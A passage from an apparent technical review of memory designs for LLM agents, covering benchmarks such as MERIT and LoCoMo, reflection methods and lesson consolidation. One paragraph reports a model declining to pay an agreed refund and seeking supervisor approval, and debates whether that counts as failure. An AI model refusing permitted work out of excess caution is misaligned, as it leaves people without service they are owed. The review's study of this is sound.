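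A hybrid gives the agent results from two designs, such as a store of facts that the system overwrites and an embedding search over old transcripts. The transcripts are meant to supply details that the extracted facts leave out. "Hybrid" can also mean a single search that combines several scores, as Mem0's now does with scores for meaning, shared words and names.

### Answering questions about the past

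Developers have mostly compared these systems by asking them questions about long conversations. The usual test, LoCoMo, has ten artificial conversations, each with up to 35 sessions. Some questions need only one fact, while others need dates, general knowledge or facts from several sessions. Some have no answer in the conversation. LongMemEval has 500 questions about conversation histories of about 115,000 tokens or more, and includes facts that change.

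LoCoMo is a weak test of whether an agent needs a memory system, because a modern model can read the whole conversation. When Chhikara and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini all 26,000 or so tokens, a judging model accepted 72.9% of its answers, compared with 66.9% using Mem0 and 61.0% using the best plain embedding search. But Mem0 supplied under 1,800 tokens per question, and 95% of its responses took less than 1.5 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for the full conversation.

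Extra structure doesn't clearly help either. Terranova, Ross and Birch (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering*, found that with GPT-4o mini, plain embedding search beat A-Mem on all five types of LoCoMo question and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The two methods used different embedding models, though, which may explain part of the gap.

MemoryAgentBench covers more than finding facts. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, feed an agent between about 100,000 and 1.4 million tokens in pieces, then ask questions that test four competencies:

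- Accurate retrieval is finding the right passage.
- Test-time learning means picking up a new task from examples in the history, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories.
- Long-range understanding requires the whole text, for instance to summarize a novel.
- Selective forgetting means going by the newer of two contradictory facts.

The table gives average scores with GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. "Recent history" means the model read as much of the latest text as fit in its context window.

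| Competency | Recent history in context | BM25 word search | Mem0 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate retrieval | 49.2 | 60.5 | 32.6 |
| Test-time learning | 48.6 | 44.5 | 21.2 |
| Long-range understanding | 46.2 | 35.6 | 20.7 |
| Selective forgetting | 25.0 | 25.5 | 10.0 |

Search helped when the answer was in one passage and hurt when it depended on the whole text. Mem0 did badly throughout, perhaps because its developers built it to extract facts from chats, while much of this material is novels, documents and lists of examples.

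Selective forgetting was the hardest, even though the systems were told that newer facts had higher serial numbers and should take priority. When a question required combining several facts, no system got more than 7% right. The questions were manageable with a shorter history, since the reasoning model o4-mini answered 80% of them correctly with 6,000 tokens, but only 14% with 32,000. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would presumably do better.

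### From answers to actions

All these tests use direct questions, such as "What refund did we agree for the coffee machine?" A customer is more likely to write "Please pay the refund we agreed." The agent then has to notice that the amount is missing, search for it, and enter it in the right field of the right tool. If the search returns both $60 and $75, the agent has to choose one to pay, whereas in answering a question it could report both and let the reader decide.

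Mem2ActBench, the tool-call test by Shen and colleagues, comes closer to this. In its main comparison, the agent was given the tool to use and had to fill in the arguments from memory. With the largest model, A-Mem scored 35.9, again almost the same as plain embedding search at 35.3, and Mem0 scored 29.0.

As the memory systems improved, the failures shifted from records the search missed to records the agent received but didn't use. The agents were also bad at recognizing when nobody had specified a value. They invented one, sometimes prompted by unrelated history, instead of keeping the tool's default. But Shen and colleagues compared each tool call with a correct one without running it, so the agents couldn't see an error and try again.

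### MERIT: planting a fact and changing it

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested whether remembered facts change what an agent does. In their benchmark, MERIT, agents work through short series of tasks, called episodes, in retail support, IT operations and personal assistance. The agents have working tools and a database, and a program checks the database's final state.

In a retail series, one episode might plant a fact by having a customer agree on a partial refund with the agent but tell it not to pay yet. A later episode may update the fact by changing the agreed amount. The probe is a later request for the agreed refund that doesn't state the amount, and the agent succeeds only if it pays the right sum. Other episodes need nothing from earlier ones. The IT series plant facts such as which version of a program is safe to go back to, and the assistant series plant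 preferences and dinner plans. The probes come at three levels: one fact, several facts at once, and a fact that has changed.

A probe tests memory only if the agent can't get the answer elsewhere. Before each run, a leak check confirms that the value appears in neither the probe's text nor the initial database. In early trials, some agents paid the refund too soon, during the planting episode, so the database was already correct when the probe began. MERIT now counts a success only if the database changes from incorrect to correct during the probe.

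Mishra and Mishra compared six memory conditions. They ran a pilot of 9,940 episodes with GPT-4.1 mini, then 13,500 more episodes with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All 23,440 episodes together cost $42.57. The table gives the range of success rates on updated facts across the three domains. In the last column, the range also covers the different models. The published comparison of the three models omits the hybrid.

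| Memory | What the agent receives | Pilot | Three models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing from earlier episodes | 0% | 0–5% |
| Full replay | All earlier transcripts | 95–100% | 100% |
| Embedding retrieval | The stored text most similar to the request | 35–70% | 30–95% |
| Rolling summary | A summary that a model rewrites after every episode | 70–100% | 80–100% |
| Fact store | Extracted facts, with old values overwritten | 75–100% | 70–100% |
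| Hybrid | Fact store and embedding retrieval together | 50–80% | — |

In the pilot, agents without memory failed every dependent task in all three domains and at all three levels, though they completed 83 to 100% of the independent ones. Agents with any type of memory completed 55 to 100% of the tasks that needed one unchanged fact. The dependent tasks were designed to need facts that an agent can't work out by reasoning, such as an agreed refund. The zero success rate without memory therefore shows that the leak check worked. It can't show that memory matters more than planning, because MERIT didn't vary how the agents planned.

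Embedding retrieval did worst of all the memories on updated facts because, as the address example suggests, it returned old and new values together with nothing to show which was newer. Replay avoids this by keeping events in order. The fact store overwrites the old value, and the rolling summary in effect does the same, because the model rewrites it each time and keeps the latest value.

Replay succeeded only 60% of the time on retail tasks that needed several facts, even though every fact was in the context. The transcripts of these tasks suggest that agents used the facts closest to the wording of the request and left out the others.

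### The agent had the right value and did something else

In the pilot, embedding retrieval returned the latest value in 55 of the updated-fact probes, and the agent acted on it in 30. Mishra and Mishra call the other 25 (45%) ignored memories. The scores move in steps of 5 points, which implies 20 dependent tasks per domain at each level, or 60 in all. If so, retrieval missed the latest value only about five times, and in most of the failures the agent retrieved the value but didn't act on it.

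"Ignored" is misleading for some of these cases. In the traces, agents that received both values sometimes averaged them, asked the customer or picked the old one. An agent that pays last week's amount has used its memory, but it has used an outdated value. The 45% therefore combines two kinds of failure, acting on outdated facts and not using what the search returned, and the published figures don't separate them.

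The true rate is also probably a bit lower. A program checked whether the agent had used a value by searching for it in the tool calls, so it missed values that the agent had reformatted. A person who reviewed 100 episodes judged that the program had missed the agent's use of the memory in seven, and agreed with the program on the rest.

Mishra and Mishra conclude that retrieval memory has no way to choose between old and new records, and that its unpredictability is inherent in the design. Their results fit this conclusion, but the retrieval they tested gave the agent no dates. Murshed's results suggest that dates might have prevented many of these failures, at least in question answering. Nobody seems to have run MERIT with dated records, which would be an easy and useful test.

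### Why the hybrid did worse than its better half

The agent did worse on updated facts in all three domains when it had both a fact store and embedding retrieval than when it had the fact store alone, because the search brought back old values that the fact store had overwritten.

Mishra and Mishra also planted outdated records in the retail tasks. When these made up 30% of the records, the hybrid's success rate fell by 25 points, the only drop that was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The fact store's success rate fell by 20 points. An earlier version of the fact store had lost at most 5 points because it extracted facts with fixed text patterns that rejected the planted records.

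They had first run the whole pilot with such simple versions, then replaced them with better ones, and some scores changed by more than the differences between designs. The simple "summary" just cut off old text, and it scored 0%, 15% and 0% on updated facts in the three domains. With a model writing the summary, the scores were 100%, 70% and 100%. In IT operations, the fact store's score on tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40% when a language model replaced hand-tuned patterns, because the model missed facts that the patterns had found. Switching retrieval from word matching to embeddings raised its scores on updated facts by only 10 to 25 points.

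This makes it hard to generalize about "fact stores". Mishra and Mishra tested one extraction prompt, one summary prompt and one embedding model. They reasonably wrote their own versions to compare designs without the tuning that goes into commercial products, but a buyer can't infer from the results how Mem0 or any other product would perform.

### What the memory costs

For retail tasks with a single fact, an episode without memory cost $0.00046. The fact store raised this to $0.00066, embedding retrieval to $0.00073, summaries to $0.00095, the hybrid to $0.00111 and full replay to $0.00126. These figures include the cost of the extra model calls that write and search the memory.

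Mishra and Mishra divided each memory's gain in success rate by its extra cost. This ratio was highest for the fact store in retail and personal assistance, and for embedding retrieval in IT operations, where the extractor missed facts. The best option's ratio in each domain was 2.7 to 3.9 times that of replay.

At these prices, hardly any business would choose one type of memory over another to save a twentieth of a cent, since paying one customer the wrong refund costs far more. But the series had only five episodes, and the cost of replay grows with every transcript. For an agent with thousands of past tasks, replay would be much more expensive than these ratios suggest.

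### Do the results hold for other models?

In the larger run, GPT-4.1 mini handled all memory operations, so only the acting agent changed. The domain where retrieval failed most often depended on the agent's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% of the updated facts right in retail and 95% in IT, but only 30% in personal assistance, where tasks need several facts. GPT-4.1 got 70% right in retail, 45% in IT and 60% in personal assistance.

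Chance also strongly affected the scores. When Mishra and Mishra repeated the retail test three times with GPT-4.1 mini and newly generated tasks, retrieval scored 45%, 90% and 75%. Each score came from only 20 tasks, so a single score is unreliable. When results were pooled across domains, however, summaries beat retrieval by 28 to 44 points, depending on the model, and the lower end of the confidence interval was at least 15 points for each model. Undated retrieval therefore does seem weaker than summaries, though how much weaker in any one domain is very uncertain.

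Two stronger models also took the retail test. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0% without memory, 75% with retrieval, 90% with the hybrid, and 100% with each of the other methods. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 0% without memory, but it scored only 75% with full replay, while every other model in the comparison scored 100%. In the transcripts, Opus quoted the right amount but declined to pay it. Its stated reason was that the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said, and it requested a supervisor's approval.

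Refusing may well be right, since a customer who talks an agent into a larger refund over several sessions looks much like a fraudster. MERIT counts the refusal as a failure, so a cautious model can look like one with bad memory when models are compared. To correct for this, Mishra and Mishra compare each model with its own score under full replay, which shows how often it acts when no information is missing.

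The tasks and customers in MERIT are artificial, and the customers follow a script. MERIT measures how well each memory supplies a fact when a task needs one, but not how often real tasks need one.

### When the task does not need the past

Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, gave a coding agent running GPT-6 Luna 500 real software problems in roughly the order they arose, so that memories from one could help with later ones. They tested Mem0 and two other memory systems over 8,000 runs. The agent solved 73.0% of the problems without memory and between 72.7% and 73.4% with it. These differences are smaller than those between repeated runs without memory.

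A language model then traced what the agent did with each memory it received. On average, only about 1.4% of the entries in each batch from Mem0 were relevant. Across the three systems, the agent did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant entries. The judging model found 714 entries that the agent had acted on. It judged that 421 of them had helped and 16 had done harm, and it couldn't determine the effect of another 213.

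This doesn't contradict MERIT. Each software problem comes with a description and the full code, so an agent can usually find what it needs without knowing about earlier problems. Mem0 was also at a disadvantage because in this set-up it extracted memories only from the conversation, not from tool calls and their results, where a coding agent learns most about a project. Mem0 still raised the cost of each run by about 38%, so adding retrieval to an agent whose tasks are self-contained seems to be mostly a waste of money.

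### Which failures retrieval can fix

Retrieval suits an agent that lacks a fact from an earlier task, such as Mrs Petrie's address or the $60. The more an agent's work depends on such details, the more useful retrieval is.

To handle outdated facts, an agent needs more than search. It needs either dates it can see or a store that replaces old values correctly. Neither helps if the update never reaches the store. When a human colleague raised the refund to $75 by phone, the agent's record still listed $60, and the store had no conflicting entry for a program to detect.

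Retrieving a record also doesn't ensure that the agent will use it. Murshed's comparison suggests that presenting fewer and clearer records should help, but Mishra and Mishra found that some facts went unused even under full replay.

Retrieval helps least with bad planning, because the agent had no record of the mistake to retrieve when it first made it on Monday. By Tuesday the store contains the transcript of the rejected refund, so in principle the agent could find it and avoid repeating the mistake. But Tuesday's customer writes about a broken kettle, and a similarity search will tend to return other conversations about kettles. Even if the search returns Monday's transcript, the agent has to pick out one rejected call from a long exchange about a coffee machine and realize that the same rule applies to kettles.

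## Turning experience into guidance by reflection

An agent that retrieves a long transcript about using a coffee machine still has to work out how it applies to a kettle. With reflection, the agent draws the lesson in advance and later reads one sentence of advice instead of the transcript. The quality of that advice depends on the diagnosis behind it, and models are often wrong about why they failed.

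### Reflexion: advice for the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives an agent several attempts at the same task and has it write to itself between attempts. An evaluator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The evaluator can be another model, a set of tests, or a simple rule, such as flagging an agent that keeps taking the same action and getting the same response. After a failure, the agent reads its own trajectory and explains in the first person what went wrong and what it will do differently. The program adds this reflection to a list, keeps only the latest one to three, and puts them in the context when the agent starts the task again. The program doesn't need to search the list because every reflection is about the same task.

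One example comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from a desk that also held the lamp, then went to a second desk and tried twice to use a lamp that wasn't there. It reflected that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on the first desk. The next attempt succeeded, but the agent again took the mug first. So the reflection helped by recording the lamp's location, a fact about one room, and its advice about order made no difference.

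With GPT-3, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without reflecting. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, reflection raised GPT-4's success rate from 80% to 91%. But it did not clearly improve results on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts. A much weaker model solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without reflection.

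Reflection also needs a reliable signal of failure. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 30 without help and 34 when it wrote tests, ran them and reflected on the results. When it reflected without tests, it solved 26, because it couldn't tell when its code was already correct and so made harmful edits.

In this design, the agent keeps a lesson only for the task that produced it. The program must also be able to reset the task, which is easy in a simulated kitchen but impossible once a refund has been sent.

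### ExpeL: insights that a model votes on

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, carried lessons over to new tasks. Their agent first works through a set of training tasks and uses Reflexion to retry the ones it fails. GPT-4 then reads the trajectories in small groups, either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or several successes on different tasks. Each time, it also sees the current list of insights, and it can add an insight, edit one, or vote for or against one. Every insight has an importance count:

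$$c = 2 + \text{upvotes} + \text{edits} - \text{downvotes}$$

The program deletes an insight when its count reaches zero, so it takes two downvotes to remove a new one. This offers some protection against a bad conclusion from one unusual run, though repeated rewriting can damage a good lesson. After training, ExpeL combines guidance with retrieval by putting the full list of insights into the context for every new task, along with a few successful trajectories from similar tasks.

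With GPT-3.5 as the acting agent, ExpeL raised the success rate from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld and from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia articles. Insights alone did better than retrieved trajectories alone on HotpotQA (36% against 31%) but worse on ALFWorld (50% against 55%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that general advice on analysing search results helps on HotpotQA, while ALFWorld depends on exact sequences of actions that an agent can copy.

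They also tried giving GPT-4 the agent's reflections as extra material for writing insights. The HotpotQA score fell from 39% to 29%, almost back to its level without any learning. They suspect that some reflections contained invented claims that misled GPT-4.

### ReasoningBank: lessons from unmarked work

A deployed agent usually has no training stage, and often nobody confirms whether it got a task right. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a memory designed for these conditions that starts empty and grows as the agent works.

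After each task, a model judges from the request and the trajectory whether the agent succeeded. It then writes at most three items explaining why the agent succeeded or what to learn from its failure. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content, and the prompt calls for lessons that don't depend on a particular website or request. The program stores the items with the original request and never merges or deletes any. When a new task arrives, an embedding search finds the most similar past request, and the program adds the items from that task to the agent's instructions. Before each action, the agent has to discuss whether to use each item.

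On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. Storing whole trajectories instead raised Gemini 2.5 Flash only to 42.1%. On the software problems of SWE-bench Verified, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points and needed fewer steps.

Ouyang and colleagues also measured how much failures help. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Most of the gain came from successes. A rival system that stores successful routines dropped from 44.4% to 42.2% when it was also given failures, so failures seem to help only if a model first draws lessons from them.

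The judging model was right about success or failure only 72.7% of the time on these tasks. To test whether this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues flipped some of the correct labels at random and found that accuracies between 70% and 90% gave similar results. That is only partly reassuring, because a real judge's errors aren't random. A model that mistakes one kind of wrong refund for a right one will probably do so every time and store the same bad lesson.

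### What the refund agent would store

The three designs would turn Monday's rejected refund into different texts, roughly as follows.

| Design | Stored text | When the agent reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexion | "The tool rejected my refund because I hadn't run the policy check. Next time I will check this order first, then refund it." | At the next attempt at Monday's refund |
| ExpeL | "Before calling a tool that pays or changes something, run any check that the tools offer for it." (importance 2) | At every later task |
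| ReasoningBank | *Title:* Check policy before refunding. *Description:* The refund tool needs a policy check from the same session. *Content:* "Run the check in the current session, even if an earlier session did so. If the tool rejects a refund, look for a missing step before trying again." | When a later request resembles Monday's |

ReasoningBank still searches by the similarity of requests, so when Tuesday's customer writes about a broken kettle, it might retrieve a lesson about descaling kettles instead of the one about refunds. ExpeL avoids this by showing the agent every lesson, which works only while the list is short.

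An agent can receive a lesson and still not follow it. *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (Wu and Qu, 2025) added a program that checks each action against fixed constraints before the agent carries it out. Using rules learned from 60 other ALFWorld tasks, the agent solved 87.8% of 74 new tasks in one attempt each, and 91.4% when the check was added. Wu and Qu didn't test the check without the rules, so it may not need them. The shop's refund tool already has this kind of check, which is why Monday's mistake led to one rejected call and no lost money.

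### When the diagnosis is wrong

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined public logs of Reflexion running on ALFWorld with GPT-3.5. The agent had written at least one reflection on 50 of the 134 tasks. To find tasks on which it kept writing the same thing, they defined a reflection repetition rate:

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\text{later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one}}{\text{all reflections after the first}}$$

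A reflection is a near copy if its text is at least 85% similar to an earlier one. The rate was 0.5 or more on 16 of the 50 tasks. The agent wrote 121 reflections on those tasks, and none mentioned the task's object. One task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the program showed the agent the correct task at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, in which the agent writes down a false account, reads it back and builds on it.

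They blame vague feedback. In ALFWorld, the agent learns only that it failed, so it has to guess why. On HumanEval, where a failed test points to the error, the agent got stuck like this on 4 of 23 problems. It got stuck on 55 of 67 on WebShop, where, as in ALFWorld, the feedback gives no reason for the failure. These tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't establish it.

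Their remedy moves part of the diagnosis from the model to a program, which searches the trajectory for actions that had no effect and actions the agent kept repeating. The program lists these in the prompt, and the model only has to explain them and write a new plan. With this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also restates the task, which could by itself explain much of the improvement in naming the object.

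The agent still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts. With no memory, it solved two on the first attempt, whereas with its own reflections it had needed seven and eight attempts for those tasks. That suggests false reflections can do harm, but the baseline is confusing. Dixit and colleagues report that ordinary reflection solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, yet they also list attempt counts below ten from the original logs for 12 of them. The evidence that agents write false reflections is much stronger than the evidence about how those reflections affect performance.

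GPT-3.5 is also very old. When Dixit and colleagues switched to GPT-4o mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, though the agent still solved only two tasks. Current models presumably don't confuse mugs with tomatoes, but they could still make subtler errors. If the refund tool returned only the word "rejected", a model might reasonably conclude that the amount was too high and write "Ask a supervisor before refunding more than $50." ExpeL would then include that rule in every later task. A program that listed the rejected call, the policy check and the accepted call in order would make the real cause much easier to see.

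### How well models explain failures

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis directly. They collected 1,821 recorded runs from six kinds of task, including text adventures, household tasks and online shopping. Two AI annotators marked the failures, and a person settled disagreements about the important ones. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B then had to decide whether a run contained a failure, find the steps where it happened, and explain it.

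Both models recognized failures about 94% of the time, which was easy because nearly all the runs contained one. But fewer than 30% of their reflections got all three parts right, and wrong explanations were the most common problem.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a lesson changes what an agent does. The agent first learns from a recorded run that contains a known mistake, then takes over another run just before the same kind of mistake would occur. When the mistake was in carrying out a single step, agents avoided it 48.5% of the time if the model had got all three parts right, and 37.3% of the time otherwise.

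When the model failed to find the right steps, agents avoided the mistake 39.6% of the time. The published figures imply that they avoided it only about 21% of the time when the model found the right steps but explained them wrongly. Mistakes that are easy to explain may also be easy to avoid, so reflection may not account for the whole gap. Still, a wrong explanation of the right step seems to be the worst case, perhaps because it is specific enough for the agent to follow.

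Lessons also transferred poorly. On the text adventures, every learning method made the agent score lower than one that had learned nothing when its lessons had just come from a different part of the benchmark. Huang and colleagues attribute this to reflections that were too specific. A refund agent would have the same problem if its lesson read "Run the policy check before refunding coffee machines," because the lesson wouldn't cover other products.

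### Suggesting the next tool

Written advice isn't the only way to condense experience. A tool-graph memory records which tool followed which in successful runs and uses this to suggest the agent's next call. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Evolving Multi-Turn Tool-Use Agent with Hybrid Episodic-Procedural Memory*, built such a system, called H-EPM. It draws an arrow from tool *a* to tool *b* if *b* came after *a* in a successful run, and gives the arrow a weight:

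$$w'(a,b) = N(a,b) + c\sum_{k=1}^{N(a,b)} \frac{1}{n_k}$$

*N* is the number of successful runs that contain this step, *n* is the length of each of those runs, and *c* sets how much the system favours short runs. The program then scales the weights so that those on the arrows leaving each tool add up to 1.

Suppose *c* is 1. After looking up an order, eight successful runs of 5 steps went on to the policy check, while two runs of 10 steps searched old messages. The weights are 8 + 8/5 = 9.6 and 2 + 2/10 = 2.2, or 0.81 and 0.19 after scaling them to sum to 1. H-EPM suggests the two tools with the highest weights. The agent can also summarize its situation first, in which case H-EPM suggests the tools that followed the most similar past situations.

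In tests by Li and colleagues, H-EPM beat ReasoningBank with all five models on all three main benchmarks. On ToolSandbox, a simulated phone assistant with 34 tools, GPT-4.1 scored 63.3% without memory, 60.5% with ReasoningBank and 70.4% with H-EPM.

### The same experience as written insights

Hwang, Xuan and Kim reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (October 2026). They compared H-EPM with an insight memory built from the same experience. The insight memory groups similar situation summaries collected by H-EPM, including those from failed runs, and the agent's own model writes down what to do and what to avoid for each group. At every step, the program compares the latest five messages with the stored summaries and shows the agent the insights from the groups containing the two closest matches.

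They also tested ToolNet, an older tool graph that shows the agent only the tools that have previously followed the last one it used. The agents ran on nine open-weight models, from 2 to 120 billion parameters. The benchmarks were ToolSandbox, with 207 test scenarios, and the multi-turn part of BFCL-v4, with 160 test tasks across eight software interfaces. Nine models on two benchmarks give 18 comparisons with the no-memory baseline for each type of memory, and Hwang and colleagues ran every combination three times. The changes below are in points on a 100-point scale.

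| Memory | Average change, ToolSandbox | Average change, BFCL-v4 | Significant gains (of 18) | Significant losses (of 18) | Model calls on ToolSandbox, relative to no memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToolNet | −1.9 | −12.1 | 0 | 12 | 0.96 |
| H-EPM | +1.6 | +2.4 | 4 | 0 | 2.72 |
| Insights | +2.9 | +4.7 | 9 | 1 | 1.03 |

Insights did better than either graph and needed hardly any extra model calls, though the longer prompts used 43% more tokens on ToolSandbox. The one significant loss was on ToolSandbox, where Ministral-3-8B fell from 63.1 to 53.9 with insights, but it scored 62.2 when the insights came only from successful runs. The same model gained almost ten points on BFCL-v4.

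Hwang and colleagues also tested two stronger models on ToolSandbox, and the type of memory hardly affected their scores. GPT-4.1 scored 72.4 without memory and 72.9 with insights, and GPT-5.1 scored 70.1 and 70.2 respectively. Insights therefore help small and mid-sized models most clearly, and might help the strongest models of late 2026 very little.

The conflict with Li and colleagues is hard to explain. The choice of model to play the user doesn't seem to explain it, because H-EPM still brought no significant gain on the two models Hwang and colleagues tried when they switched to the simulated user from the original tests. Timing may be part of the explanation, since ReasoningBank searches once, at the start of a task, when a user may not have explained much yet, while the newer insight memory searches at every step. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because ExpeL, which shows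 its whole list from the start, also beat both graphs when Hwang and colleagues tried it on two models.

### Why the tool graph sometimes helped

Hwang and colleagues examined the ToolSandbox runs where Mistral-Small-3.2-24B failed without H-EPM but succeeded with it, and identified the turns that made the difference. H-EPM had suggested the right tool in only 30% of those turns. In another 50%, the agent ignored a wrong suggestion and called the right tool. In the rest, the agent couldn't complete the request with the tools it had, and it followed a useless suggestion without being penalized.

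They then changed parts of the system on three models. In the oracle ("always correct") version, the program replaces H-EPM's suggestion with the right next tool. Under the instruction in the table, an agent without memory must not answer or give up until it has tried the available tools.

| Set-up (ToolSandbox score) | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
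| No memory | 54.5 | 57.9 | 58.8 |
| H-EPM | 60.3 | 62.0 | 55.4 |
| H-EPM, random suggestions | 57.1 | 66.3 | 55.3 |
| H-EPM, no suggestions | 60.2 | 63.3 | 59.8 |
| H-EPM, always correct | 68.2 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| Instruction only | 59.4 | 64.5 | 62.1 |
| Insights | 62.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| Insights and instruction | 67.1 | 67.5 | 64.0 |

H-EPM helped two of the three models, and removing its suggestions reduced their performance little or not at all. The plain instruction produced most of the gain on Mistral-Small and a larger gain than H-EPM on gpt-oss-20b. The agents seem to have improved because they tried more tool calls before giving up. In the scenarios where they failed without memory but succeeded with H-EPM, they made about twice as many calls with H-EPM.

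In the same test, a short instruction to keep trying did about as well on these three models as the whole insight memory. Using both did better than using either, by 1.9 to 7.7 points over the instruction alone, so the insights must contain something beyond encouragement. Encouraging an agent to keep trying would also be risky in a shop, where a tool call can pay out money.

### Four decision errors

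The three models failed many scenarios even with correct suggestions at every turn. Hwang and colleagues sorted 138 of these failures by the decision that went wrong. If a failure fitted several categories, they assigned it to the earliest in the order below. The examples are from the refund case.

| Decision | Example of an error | Failures with correct suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to call a tool ("call necessity") | Telling the customer that a refund is impossible without trying, or paying before the photo arrives | 81 |
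| Which tool to call ("tool selection") | Cancelling the order instead of refunding part of it | 6 |
| In what order ("dependency") | Calling the refund tool before the policy check | 7 |
| With what arguments ("argument") | Refunding $180 instead of $60 | 44 |

In 59 of the 81 cases in the first row, the agent failed to make a necessary call, which explains why an instruction to keep trying works so well. Correct suggestions left few errors in the choice or order of tools, but suggesting the next tool doesn't help when the agent stops too early or fills in the wrong date.

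To see which errors insights repair, Hwang and colleagues looked at 29 scenarios in which H-EPM had made Mistral-Small or gpt-oss-20b do worse. With insights, the agents succeeded in 22 of them. Insights repaired all the ordering and argument errors, and some of the errors about whether to call a tool and which one to call.

This is weaker evidence of repair than it sounds, because the agents had already done well in these scenarios without memory. It mainly shows that insights avoid the damage the graph caused. Insights also turned 90 of 226 no-memory failures into successes across the three models in the table, but Hwang and colleagues didn't sort those by type of error.

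Two examples show how insights can change an agent's behavior. In one, a user asked how long it was until Christmas. With H-EPM, the agent looked up the current time but ignored the result and calculated from a made-up date. With insight memory, it had a stored insight to get the current time and not assume the date, and it answered correctly. In the other, a user asked for a reminder at 5 p.m. without giving its content. With H-EPM, the agent created one that just read "Reminder", but with insight memory, an insight about missing details led it to ask what the reminder should say.

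Combining both memories did worse than using insights alone on seven of the nine models. In one case, a user couldn't get the phone's location, and the context contained an insight that low-battery mode blocks location services, so the agent should turn off that mode first. With insights alone, the agent did this and succeeded. With both memories, it had the same insight but followed H-EPM's suggestion to turn on location services directly, got an error, and told the user that it couldn't change the phone's settings.

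### What guidance can and cannot supply

The battery setting and the policy check are both requirements that a tool's description leaves out, so an agent without memory has to rediscover them each time. Guidance suits this problem well because one sentence covers every later case, including new products and customers. It can also help with some planning errors the first time an agent does a kind of task. An agent that had learned from handling exchanges to "run any available check before changing an order" might have run the policy check on Monday, before its first refund.

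Guidance helps an agent fill in a tool argument only if the agent can look up the value. The agent with the Christmas question could get the current time from a tool once it knew to do so. No tool in the shop returns last week's agreement, and a general lesson doesn't contain the amount. For the $60 refund, guidance can at most supply a rule such as "When a customer mentions an agreed amount, find the record of the agreement before paying." That rule works only if someone has stored the record and kept it up to date.

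## How lessons degrade when a model keeps rewriting them

An agent that writes a few lessons after every task soon has hundreds of them, many nearly identical. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a memory system built at IBM. Agents kept learning the same trick for reading results that span several pages, and the copies pushed other advice out of the search results.

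In consolidation, a model reads several episodes or lessons and rewrites them as fewer, more general ones. A system that runs for months repeats this many times, and each rewrite starts from the previous one's output. The model might rewrite a lesson about refunds a hundred times without anyone comparing it with the refund that prompted it.

Repeated rewriting can make lessons worse, sometimes to the point that the agent would do better with no memory. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes one form of this, "context collapse", in which a model rewrites its whole store into a short and much less useful summary.

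### How this differs from catastrophic forgetting

Training a neural network on a second task can change the weights that the first task depended on, so the network fails at the first task. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Consolidating lessons doesn't change the weights. The model fails because it follows bad advice in the lessons, and it could still do the task if someone deleted them.

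Mixing old tasks with new ones during training usually reduces catastrophic forgetting, but in a 2026 study of consolidation, mixing different kinds of task made the lessons worse because the model combined procedures that didn't belong together. The lessons also got worse when the model saw only the same problems repeatedly.

### The same solutions, consolidated on different schedules

That study used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The researchers generated the puzzles from six rules for choosing objects, such as the largest one or those inside a frame, and seven ways to change them, such as recolouring or mirroring. They called the sequence of tasks ARC-AGI Stream. In the main experiments, the consolidating model received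 correct solutions, so misdiagnosed failures couldn't explain bad lessons.

The researchers had the model consolidate the same solutions into lessons in one pass, separately for each type of puzzle, or in a stream that updated the lessons after every few puzzles. The stream gave the worst results. Of 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, it solved 18 with lessons written in one pass and only 10 with lessons from the stream, although both sets of lessons drew on the correct solutions to these puzzles.

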